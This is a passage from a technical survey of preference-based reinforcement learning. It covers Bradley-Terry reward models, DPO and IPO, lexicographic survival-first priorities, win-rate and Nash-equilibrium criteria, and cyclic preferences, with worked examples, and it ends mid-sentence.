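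Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the judge picked $c_1$, the reverse if the judge picked $c_2$, and both are ½ for a tie. With a predicted gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks the clip with the higher score and 1.31 otherwise. The method leaves pairs that the judge could not compare out of the data, but the reward model still ranks them because it gives every clip a number. The method therefore treats the judge's preferences as complete even when they are not.

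The comparisons determine only differences in reward. A constant added to the reward at every step cancels out because both clips have the same length, but it would matter in a task with episodes of different lengths. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they average zero. They also removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, but they did so because an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals something about the goal.

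### Results from 2017

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences about each task, and hid the task's real reward from the agent. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most games, better than the real reward on Enduro, stuck on the first level of Qbert |
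| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | A two-legged robot moves forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the episode, with some confusion when the background changes |

The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and members of the team judged the clips. Judging clips for the backflip took them less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues report in the published abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, they estimated that a day of computing cost $25 and 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage, so labels were no longer much more expensive than computing.

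There is less evidence for human judges than for simulated ones, because each result with human labels comes from a single run, while results with labels computed from the real reward are averages of three or five runs. On most robotics tasks, human labels were between 50% and 100% as efficient as computed ones. They did better than computed labels on a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked judges to prefer an upright posture.

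Another test trained the model to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of fitting comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari, where clipping reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

New comparisons have to be collected throughout training because the agent's behaviour changes. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over.

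### Which step earned the preference

The judge compares whole clips, and the algorithm has to work out which steps made one better. Suppose a robot grasps a cup and places it on a table in one clip, and grasps it and drops it in the other. Both clips include the grasp, so if the judge prefers the first, placing must be better than dropping. But if the judge prefers "reach, then place" to "grasp, then drop", the algorithm can't tell whether reaching was better than grasping or placing was better than dropping. To separate the two, it needs comparisons of clips that combine the steps differently.

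Wirth and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this credit assignment problem. The judge can compare single actions or states, but then has to foresee what each will lead to. Alternatively, the algorithm can score whole trajectories without dividing the score among the steps, but then it cannot use standard methods that need a reward at each step.

Fitting the sum in Christiano and colleagues' model automatically divides the credit among the steps, provided that the judge's opinion is also a sum over steps. If the judge wants the agent's actions in two states to differ, as in Abel and colleagues' example, no such sum fits unless the reward model's input includes the earlier action. Clips that begin in different situations are also a problem, because the judge may prefer one only because it had a better start.

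Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Judges needed some time to understand even a short clip, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time was roughly proportional to clip length.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collect more than one bit of information from each pair of trajectories. Their judges watch two full trajectories, name the respects in which the two differ, such as speed, hygiene or care, and say which is better in each. A single reward model takes the respect's name as an extra input, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to each answer separately. The model's input also includes everything the robot has observed so far, so its scores can depend on earlier steps. The policy takes a target score for each respect, so a user can change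 its behaviour after training.

On one task, moving toast to a plate with a spatula, 295 pairs produced more than 1,477 separate judgements under 41 names. Torne and colleagues report that collecting each judgement this way was about 50% faster than asking for one overall preference. With five judgements per pair, each pair still takes longer, about two and a half times as long if "50% faster" means half the time.

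On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The simulations help check whether this gain comes only from having more labels. With the same number of judgements, overall preferences reached 79% success on a task of rearranging objects and free-form preferences reached 84%, with a standard error of up to nine points. On a task that required a combination of speed and target absent from the demonstrations, free-form preferences had about 60% higher throughput. So judging separate respects seems to help most when the policy has to recombine them, and less when the labels only define success.

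### Choosing which pairs to show

Judges' time is limited, and many comparisons barely improve the reward model. So Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the judges' answers, then showed judges the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) suggest one explanation in *SENIOR*. Models may disagree about a clip in which the robot hardly moves, but a person would struggle to judge it too. Their method first keeps pairs in which the robot's hand moves over a wide area, then picks those in which the hand's direction differs between the two clips. It also rewards the agent for exploring rarely visited states near those the judge has liked.

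Ni and colleagues added their method to two existing algorithms and tested them on six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window. The average success rate rose from 53% to 86% with one algorithm and from 54% to 97% with the other. These figures combine the effects of the selection rule and the exploration bonus. A program judged each pair by comparing the true rewards, which is no harder for pairs that would confuse a person, so the simulations do not test the claim that people can answer these questions more easily.

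In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose pairs by a method that has a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, the algorithm draws a reward function at random from those still plausible and trains a policy on it, which makes the agent explore without a separate exploration bonus. Judges then compare the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy.

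The more efficient version stores unlabeled pairs until together they contain enough new information. It then selects which pairs to label using experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing informative measurements. The judge can label the whole batch at once, and several judges can work in parallel.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the basic algorithm needed at most 150 labels to match an agent that received the true reward about 4.9 million times. Experimental design reduced the number of labels further. The task is simple, and the labels came from the true reward. In the worst case, the number of labels must still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the guarantee does not cover this saving.

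### How many comparisons the guarantees need

For a variant that only explores during training, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the final policy falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the optimum after about

$$\frac{\kappa\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. The constant $\kappa$ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes at the largest score gap $x$ that the assumptions allow:

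$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\sigma'(x)} = 2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}$$

When the curve is flat, the judge's answers barely change with the size of the gap, so they provide little information about it. The constant $\kappa$ is about 5 when the largest gap is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 10. The bound therefore becomes useless for goals that need very large penalties.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, drop the assumption of a known list of features. They require only that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state and action, in a sense that a kernel, a function measuring the similarity of two inputs, makes precise. In each episode, two policies start from the same state and the judge gives one answer about the complete trajectories. After $K$ episodes, the total shortfall from optimal behaviour, called the regret,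 grows no faster than about

$$K^{\,1 - \frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}$$

where $\beta > 1$ is larger for smoother problems. The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero even though the agent receives only one bit each time. It can go very slowly, though. For $\beta = 3$ the exponent is 5/6, and halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. For $\beta = 2$ it takes 4,096 times as many. The same $\kappa$ appears here too, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the largest possible gap equals the number of steps in an episode.

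### A preference that never reverses

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function to turn a gap in score into a preference probability, which is below 1 for every finite gap. If a judge always prefers survival to death, the model can therefore match this only with an infinite gap. Every increase in the gap improves the fit, so no finite gap is best. In practice, how much worse death scores than survival depends on what stops the gap from growing, such as a penalty on large weights, a limit on the size of the parameters or the end of training.

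A common correction adds half a count to each side. If survival wins all of 100 comparisons, the adjusted counts are 100.5 to 0.5 and the estimated gap is

$$\ln\frac{100.5}{0.5} = \ln 201 \approx 5.3$$

Six separate gains of one unit then outweigh an outcome that the judge never accepted. A gain of one unit is not very noticeable, since the judge would choose it only 73% of the time. The problem is worse when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent that maximises expected reward would accept a risk of death of up to 19% in exchange for a guaranteed gain of one unit.

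More comparisons of the same kind help very little, because the estimated gap grows only with the logarithm of their number.

| Score gap | How often the judge picks the worse option | Unanimous comparisons needed | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1 in 202 | 100 | 203 |
| 10 | 1 in about 22,000 | About 11,000 | About 22,000 |
| 20 | 1 in about 485 million | About 243 million | About 485 million |

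Christiano and colleagues' correction makes the fitted gap even less meaningful. They assume that judges answer at random 10% of the time, so the model's predicted probability for any choice never exceeds 95%. If one option wins at least 95% of its comparisons with another, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite, and only the penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite. Adding half a win to each option's count still leaves the best-fitting gap infinite after 100 straight wins, because 100.5 out of 101 is above 95%.

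A more fundamental problem is that the model estimates how much better an option is only from how consistently the judge chooses it. Suppose the judge also compares a five-minute wait with a six-minute wait, all else being equal, and picks the shorter one 100 times out of 100. The judge is equally consistent in both comparisons, so the estimated gap is again 5.3, and one extra minute of waiting counts as much as a death.

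Different comparisons would help more than additional ones. If the judge sees a patient who dies after six comforts next to one who survives with none, and picks survival, the gap has to be larger than six. In a task with at most 1,000 such comforts, a few comparisons between death after all 1,000 and survival with none would force the gap above 1,000. This is the same large finite penalty as in the known environment, except that the judge supplies it. But clips show only what happened, so the judge never gets to say that a one-in-a-million risk of death is too high, and the agent will weigh that risk at one millionth of the gap.

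### Direct preference optimisation

Developers of language models use the same loop, with written responses in place of clips. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. It starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the penalty.

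In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. If the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is therefore

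$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

One can train the policy on this loss directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The assumption about the judge is the same as before, and $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio serves as a real-valued utility, even though the algorithm appears to be one that learns a policy in Wirth and colleagues' classification.

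### When the penalty loses its force

Azar and colleagues (2023) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one response is always preferred to another, this method makes the reward gap between them infinite. The gap remains infinite when divided by the penalty strength $\beta$, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, however large $\beta$ is.

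They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of beating a response from another policy, minus the same kind of penalty with strength $\tau$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no preference can overwhelm the penalty. The loss for one comparison is

$$\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

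This pulls the difference towards a fixed target, whereas the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) always rewards a larger difference.

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each with probability 50%. The table lists how often the trained policy gives A.

| How often the judge prefers A | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 5$ | IPO, $\tau = 1$ | IPO, $\tau = 5$ |
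|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 60% | 52% |
| 99% | 99% | 71% | 62% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 52% |

With DPO and a strong penalty, the policy's probability of choosing the preferred option jumps from 71% to 100% when disagreement falls from 1% to zero, whereas with IPO it barely changes.

The problem also arises when preferences only look unanimous in the data. If the judge prefers A 80% of the time and gives only two answers, both will favour A in 64% of cases. If each pair gets a single answer, as is usual for language models, every recorded preference looks unanimous. Learning from other prompts can still restrain the model, as can stopping training early. Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model usually fits the data imperfectly and so keeps the gaps finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate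 reward model.

Neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss suits a goal with absolute priority. DPO drives the probability of an unacceptable response towards zero, but it does the same to any response that is consistently judged slightly worse. IPO reduces the probability only moderately in both cases. If the judge always rejects a dangerous answer, the policy in the table with $\tau = 1$ still gives it 38% of the time. A smaller $\tau$ would reduce this, but it would also reduce the probability of harmless answers that consistently lose.

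Both losses also have a weakness that does not depend on unanimity. They contain only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so the loss can fall even as both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 40% of the time each, and gives C, a third response that no judge has seen, 20% of the time. If A always beat B, a policy that gives A 1% of the time, B almost never and C 99% of the time has a very low DPO loss. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues report that DPO does lower the probability of preferred responses on common datasets, especially when the two responses differ by only a few words. They add a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

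New comparisons would reveal that a policy had moved to C, but DPO and IPO usually train on a fixed set. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) compares both with a method that keeps collecting comparisons during training. Agnihotri concludes from two benchmark environments that identifying the best policy requires these new comparisons. In a simpler problem without a sequence of states, they mattered most when the reference policy was far from the best one.

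## Learning from comparisons without a numerical reward

An agent that maximises a fitted reward behaves as if the judge's preferences met all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, whether or not they do. An agent can instead learn directly from the comparisons, but without a reward it is no longer obvious that a best policy exists.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies this question in a setting called the Direct Preference Process. This setting has finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps. What happens next may depend on the whole history, as in a conversation. The goal is expressed as a preference relation over lotteries over complete trajectories.

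Let $D^\pi(h)$ be the lottery the agent faces after history $h$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from then on. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, its lottery is at least as good as any other policy's.

Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that some policy is best at every moment. In the paper's counterexample, the agent acts twice and chance determines each observation. If a lottery contains only trajectories with one particular opening, the agent should take a certain action as often as possible, and otherwise as rarely as possible. Before it starts, the agent cannot be sure of that opening, so the best plan is never to take the action. Once the opening has happened, taking the action is better, so no policy is best at both moments.

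### Consistency

The missing condition is a weaker form of independence, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. If lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, then mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion must leave B's mixture at least as good as A's. Independence also requires the converse. Under consistency alone, mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

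Giving death a reward of minus infinity is therefore consistent, although it violates independence. A 5% limit on the probability of a crash is inconsistent because the safe route is better than the fast one, which breaks the limit, but a coin toss between them meets the limit and is better than the safe route.

If preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some optimal policy never randomises. They also prove that a policy is optimal if, for every history $h$ that can occur and every action $a$,

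$$D^\pi(h) \succeq D^\pi(h \cdot a)$$

where $h \cdot a$ means that the agent takes action $a$ once and then returns to the policy. In words, no single departure from the policy is an improvement. The proof works backwards from the last step, where one of the finitely many actions must be best. At each earlier step, consistency ensures that replacing every possible future by one at least as good cannot make the whole lottery worse. If a reward does express the preferences, the condition becomes the Bellman optimality equation.

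In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote that a version of Q-learning without rewards still lacked a preference-based equivalent of the Bellman equation. This condition is such an equivalent in that it characterises optimal behaviour step by step, but the algorithm has to carry back a distribution over trajectories, whereas Q-learning needs only one number from the next state.

### Goals with an optimal policy but no reward

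One of the paper's examples concerns an unacceptable risk. Let $E$ be a set of disastrous trajectories and $A(E)$ the probability of disaster under lottery $A$. The lottery's score is

$$\varphi(A) = \begin{cases} \text{the expected value of } u & \text{if } A(E) = 0 \\ \beta\, e^{A(E)} & \text{if } A(E) > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is an ordinary utility that always exceeds $\beta$. As printed, $\beta$ can be any real number, but the example works as intended only if $\beta$ is negative. With $\beta = 1$, a certain disaster scores 2.72 and a 1% risk only 1.01, so more risk ranks higher. With $\beta = -1$, the scores are −2.72 and −1.01, and every safe lottery scores above −1.

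These preferences are consistent, so an optimal policy exists. But they violate continuity, so no real-valued reward can express them. They also violate independence, because $u$ matters only when there is no risk. In Zhao and colleagues' cancer simulation, where every month carries some risk of death, the rule would minimise that risk and ignore everything else, even when choosing between two equally risky treatments.

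The paper's other example is a lexicographic order with two utilities, which violates only continuity and also has an optimal policy.

The theorem shows that no reward reproduces the whole ranking of lotteries. In a known, finite environment, though, a large enough finite penalty can still lead to one of the same optimal policies, as it did in the choice between routes. With a fixed number of steps, even an agent that earns more by waiting beside its goal has an optimal policy, which is to wait until the last safe moment and then move.

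Real agents cannot remember their whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent with limited memory can be optimal exactly when, for each thing it can remember at a given step, the same action is optimal after every history that leads to that memory. For example, a doctor who sees only the current tumour size can choose the best dose if that dose doesn't depend on how the tumour reached that size.

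### Preference-based policy iteration

An existence theorem does not provide a learning algorithm. Fürnkranz and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and it repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a set of sample states.
2. In each state, it tries every action and then follows the current policy to the end. Each such simulated run is called a rollout.
3. It compares the rollouts of each pair of actions. If one action wins significantly more often, it records a preference for that action.
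4. The classifiers for pairs of actions learn to predict these preferences, and their combined votes determine the new policy.

An earlier method, approximate policy iteration, learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. The comparison-based version can also learn that the third-best action beats the fifth. In a pole-balancing task with nine possible actions, the comparison-based version obtained at least one preference from 78% of the sampled states, while the earlier method could use 27%. In a task of driving a car out of a valley, the figures were 54% and 15%. As the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, the earlier method reached a good policy less often, while the comparison-based version's best success rate stayed about the same.

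Numerical rewards determined the winners in those two tasks. The cancer simulation tested the method without numerical rewards, using the survival-first rule, which leaves some treatments incomparable. It had 1,000 simulated patients and four possible monthly doses, from 0.1 to 1.0. For a patient whose tumour size and toxicity are both 1, the highest dose shrinks the tumour by 0.45 in a month and raises toxicity by 0.70. The lowest dose lets the tumour grow by 0.63 and reduces toxicity by 0.38.

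On 200 new patients, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the learned policy with the four constant doses and with random doses. The learned policy had the best average rank for death rate, and the differences were statistically significant. No random assignment of patients to constant doses could match its balance of toxicity and tumour size. So the method found a sensible treatment without anyone choosing a number like −60. But the tests did not include a policy trained on Zhao and colleagues' reward, so it is unclear whether leaving out the numbers improved the treatment.

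The method needs many comparisons. Each pair of actions gets ten pairs of rollouts, so four doses need 60 comparisons in every sampled state, and the program repeats this for each new policy. A simulator can do this easily, but a doctor could not. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) learned a competent policy on a cancer-treatment task from only a couple of dozen expert rankings. It needed so few partly because it fitted an approximate numerical return to the rankings, and partly because it chose which new policy to show the expert next.

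### Ordinal rewards and quantiles

Sometimes the designer can rank the possible rewards but does not know their sizes. For this case, Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, describes each policy with two vectors. The first lists the expected number of times the policy earns each reward, and the second lists the expected number of times it earns that reward or a better one.

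Football again provides an example. Suppose each of three tactics leads to ten events:

| Tactic | Throw-ins | Corners | Goals | Corners or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

P has more goals than Q and also more goals and corners combined, so P has the higher total for any values that respect the order. P and R are harder to compare, because P has one more goal but R has three more goals and corners combined. P is better only if the difference in value between a goal and a corner is more than three times the difference between a corner and a throw-in. The designer only has to decide whether that is true, rather than choose a value for each of the three events.

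Weng also covers the case where the designer can rank some complete trajectories but not individual rewards. Both versions still assume that correct real-valued rewards exist but are unknown. They make the choice of reward less arbitrary but keep the Archimedean property.

Quantile criteria use the order of outcomes without assuming that numerical values underlie it. Gilbert and Weng developed reinforcement learning algorithms for these criteria in 2016. The agent might maximise its median outcome, or the outcome it matches or exceeds 90% of the time. Assigning different numbers to the outcomes does not change which policy is best if their order stays the same, because each policy's median is still the same outcome.

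However, quantiles violate consistency. A gamble that pays 5 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise has a median of 5, which is better than a certain 4. If both options are preceded by a 40% chance of getting 0, the gamble pays 5 only 36% of the time, so its median falls to 0, while the other option still pays 4 60% of the time and has a median of 4. An agent that maximises its median therefore plans to take the certain 4, but prefers the gamble once the initial risk has passed.

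### Updates that use only ranks

Best-of-$n$ selection is the simplest rank-only method. A model produces $n$ responses to the same prompt, a judge or a scoring program picks the best, and the developer either shows it to the user or trains the model to imitate it. Squaring positive scores or taking their logarithm doesn't change which response is picked.

If there are no ties, the selected response beats a fresh one with probability $n/(n+1)$. The fresh response loses unless it is the best of all $n+1$, and each is equally likely to be the best. Selecting the best of 4 responses therefore gives a win rate of 80%, and selecting the best of 16 gives 94%, whatever the scores are.

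This works well when the judge ranks the responses themselves, but it can fail badly when the judge ranks outcomes that depend on luck. Suppose a risky treatment cures 10% of patients and kills the other 90%, while a safe one always leaves the patient alive but uncured. In a batch of 16 patients, 8 on each treatment, the risky treatment has a 57% chance of curing at least one. A program that imitates the best trajectory of each batch would therefore choose the risky treatment in most batches.

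Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, rank actions within an ordinary reinforcement learning loop. Their algorithm, Dual-Feedback Actor, takes a past state from memory and compares the action the agent took there with the one it took in the most similar stored state. It labels the action with the higher estimated value $Q$ as preferred, then trains the policy to make that action more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

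The label depends only on which $Q$ is larger, so rescaling the $Q$-values doesn't change it. But the label still depends on the numerical rewards, because $Q$ is their expected sum. If the designer squares the rewards, the expected sums may rank the actions differently, as in the football example. The method can also learn from human comparisons, which require no numerical reward.

Khorasani and colleagues report that the algorithm trained more stably on six simulated control tasks and performed as well as or better than soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns directly from the rewards. In a grid environment with random moves, it outperformed methods that first fit a reward model. The comparisons there came from the Bradley-Terry model, under which a consistent set of scores always exists, so the result does not show how the algorithm handles judges who contradict themselves.

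### Cyclic preferences

Without a return, one needs another way to decide which of two policies is better. According to Weng, most work on preference-based reinforcement learning uses win rates, where one policy beats another if its trajectories win more often than they lose. A policy that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory. There may be no such policy, because the comparisons can form a cycle.

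This can happen even if the judge ranks all outcomes consistently. Number nine outcomes from 1, the worst, to 9, the best, and let each policy lead to three of them with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Beats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 5/9 |

The three win rates in such a cycle can average at most two thirds. When a consistent judge ranks one outcome from each policy, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true, so the three win rates add up to at most 2. The same limit holds for a group of judges with different rankings, as long as each judge is consistent.

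If each policy beats the next 70% of the time, the rates add up to 2.1, so some of the individual judgements must be cyclic. For example, a judge might choose whichever of two answers is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. With some noise in the judgements, each of these win rates could be 70%.

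The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent these preferences. If the judge compares each pair equally often, all three answers get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. An agent that maximises the score can then always give answer A, which loses to C 70% of the time.

Comparing some pairs more often than others makes the scores misleading. If the judge compares A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, and all the win rates stay at 70%, the best-fitting score for A is about 0.71 above B's and 0.36 above C's. A looks like the best answer only because the designer showed the judge A and B together most often.

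Weng describes three responses to cycles: assuming that there are none, using a voting rule that always produces a ranking, or looking for the best mixture of policies. Borda's voting rule ranks policies by their average win rate. In the 70% cycle, all three policies tie, but adding an exact copy of B breaks the tie. A then beats two opponents 70% of the time and the third 30% of the time, so its average rises to 57% and it ranks first, although A itself has not changed.

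Choosing randomly among policies, called a mixture, avoids this problem. The comparisons can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison. By the minimax theorem, some mixture wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the 70% cycle, this mixture chooses A, B and C with equal probability. If a copy of B were added, the two copies would split B's one-third probability. If C instead beat A 90% of the time, the solution would be 25% A, 50% B and 25% C, because B usually beats C.

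### Nash learning and self-play

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They first train a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a judge is to prefer the first. Since the model doesn't give each response its own score, it can represent cyclic preferences. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Two players who both use this policy are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing policy alone.

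Nash-MD improves the policy against an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference model. The successive policies provably converge to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The algorithm was tested on summarising text.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), by Yue Wu and colleagues, makes the current policy its own opponent. In the ideal form of the update, the probability of each response $y$ changes according to how often it beats the current policy:

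$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \,\succ\, \pi_t)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take the 70% cycle and a policy that gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B 42% and C 58%. With $\eta = 5$, the new probabilities are about 58%, 13% and 29%. C grows because it beats A, but once C is common, B does better, and then A again.

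The policy therefore circles around the even mixture instead of settling there. Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, but a developer usually deploys the last one. Nash-MD damps the circling by pulling the policy towards the reference model.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 60,000 prompts, with a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where another language model compares responses, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the method reached 38.8%. These are clear improvements, but the benchmark uses one fixed opponent, so it does not test the main promise of the game-theoretic approach, that no other policy beats the trained one.

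Gokul Swamy and colleagues also treat learning from comparisons as a game, and reward each trajectory for how often it beats other recent ones. Khorasani and colleagues object that this still estimates a reward, and does so from a queue of rollouts that may be out of date. Unlike the output of an ordinary reward model, this reward depends on the trajectories used for comparison, so it can change as the policy does.

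It is less clear how often cycles arise in practice. In 2025, Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved that, under a probabilistic model of people's preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real judges probably agree more than the model assumes, especially when one response is plainly wrong, so the theorem is weak evidence about any particular prompt. Liu and colleagues also showed that the Nash solution gives more than one response exactly when no response has a majority against every other.

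### A rare death in a win-rate comparison

Alexander writes that learning from comparisons "nicely side-steps" the Archimedean problem, but gives no argument. He is right about outcomes that don't involve chance, because a judge can rank them without assigning them numbers, but the problem returns when policies lead to lotteries.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 dies under policy A and none die under policy B, but A's survivors have slightly better outcomes than B's patients. A judge who always puts survival first compares one patient from each policy. The judge prefers A's patient 99.9% of the time, so an agent that maximises its win rate chooses A, even though strict priority on survival requires B.

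The error comes from counting wins, which gives a tiny improvement in comfort the same weight as a saved life, even though the judge gets every comparison right. The win rate would be the same if A's rare bad outcome were a headache instead of a death. It also stays above 50% until A kills half its patients, so a policy that kills 49% would still beat B. Even a modest finite penalty for death would rule that policy out.

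The game-theoretic solution does not help, because there is no cycle here. A beats B, so the Nash equilibrium is to choose A every time. The other rules disagree about the same two policies:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Win rate, or its Nash equilibrium | A |
| Median, or any quantile above 0.1% | A |
| Expected reward with a finite penalty for death | A, unless the penalty exceeds 999 times the gain in comfort |
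| Stochastic dominance | Neither |
| Unacceptable-risk rule with negative $\beta$ | B |
| Survival first, comfort as tie-breaker | B |

Fürnkranz and colleagues' theory compares policies by stochastic dominance. One policy is better than another only if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that level or a better one. Policy A is more likely to provide better comfort and policy B is more likely to keep the patient alive, so neither dominates.

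Their algorithm instead counts wins among ten pairs of rollouts. With a risk of one in 1,000, a death would appear in only about 1% of these tests. Even then, A would win the other nine comparisons, enough for a significant result in its favour. This problem did not appear in the cancer simulation because deaths are common there. With tumour size and toxicity both at 1, about 13% of patients die within a month.

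### What a judge would have to compare

The rules that choose B compare whole distributions. A judge can do this if told the probabilities, for example "slightly more comfort and a 0.1% risk of death" against "no risk". Someone must already know those probabilities, which usually requires a good model of the environment. For a new policy, estimating them may be the hardest part of the problem.

Another way is to show the judge larger groups of patients. If the judge sees $n$ patients from each policy and prefers the group with fewer deaths, A wins only when none of its patients die, which has probability $0.999^n$. This probability falls below 50% at $n = 693$. If the risk of death were one in a million, each group would need about 693,000 patients.

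If both policies carry some risk, the riskier one can win even when the groups are large. Suppose B kills 1 patient in 1,000 and A kills 1.1. With 1,000 patients in each group, A wins about 62% of the time, because its group often has fewer deaths by chance, and it wins ties because its patients are more comfortable. The groups would have to be far larger for the difference in risk to outweigh chance.

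No sample can show that B's risk is exactly zero. After 3,000 patients without a death, a judge can be about 95% confident that the risk is below one in 1,000. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, the judge would need about 3 million patients without a death. A judge who puts survival strictly first would still have to care about any smaller remaining risk.

A judge could avoid most of these comparisons by stating the rule once, "fewest deaths, then most comfort", and having a program estimate both quantities. But this rule is again a reward with two ranked parts, as in Hausner's theorem.

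## Learning from good-enough labels

A good-enough label records only whether an outcome meets a standard. The standard cuts an ordering into outcomes that pass and outcomes that fail, and any outcome at least as good as a passing one also passes. This cut doesn't require numerical values, so it can exist even in a non-Archimedean ordering. In Alexander's chain of mathematical theories, for example, every theory in the chain could fall short of a standard that the theory above them all meets.

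Most algorithms turn the label into a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The choice of these two numbers hardly matters. If a pass is worth $b$ and a fail is worth $a$, the expected reward is

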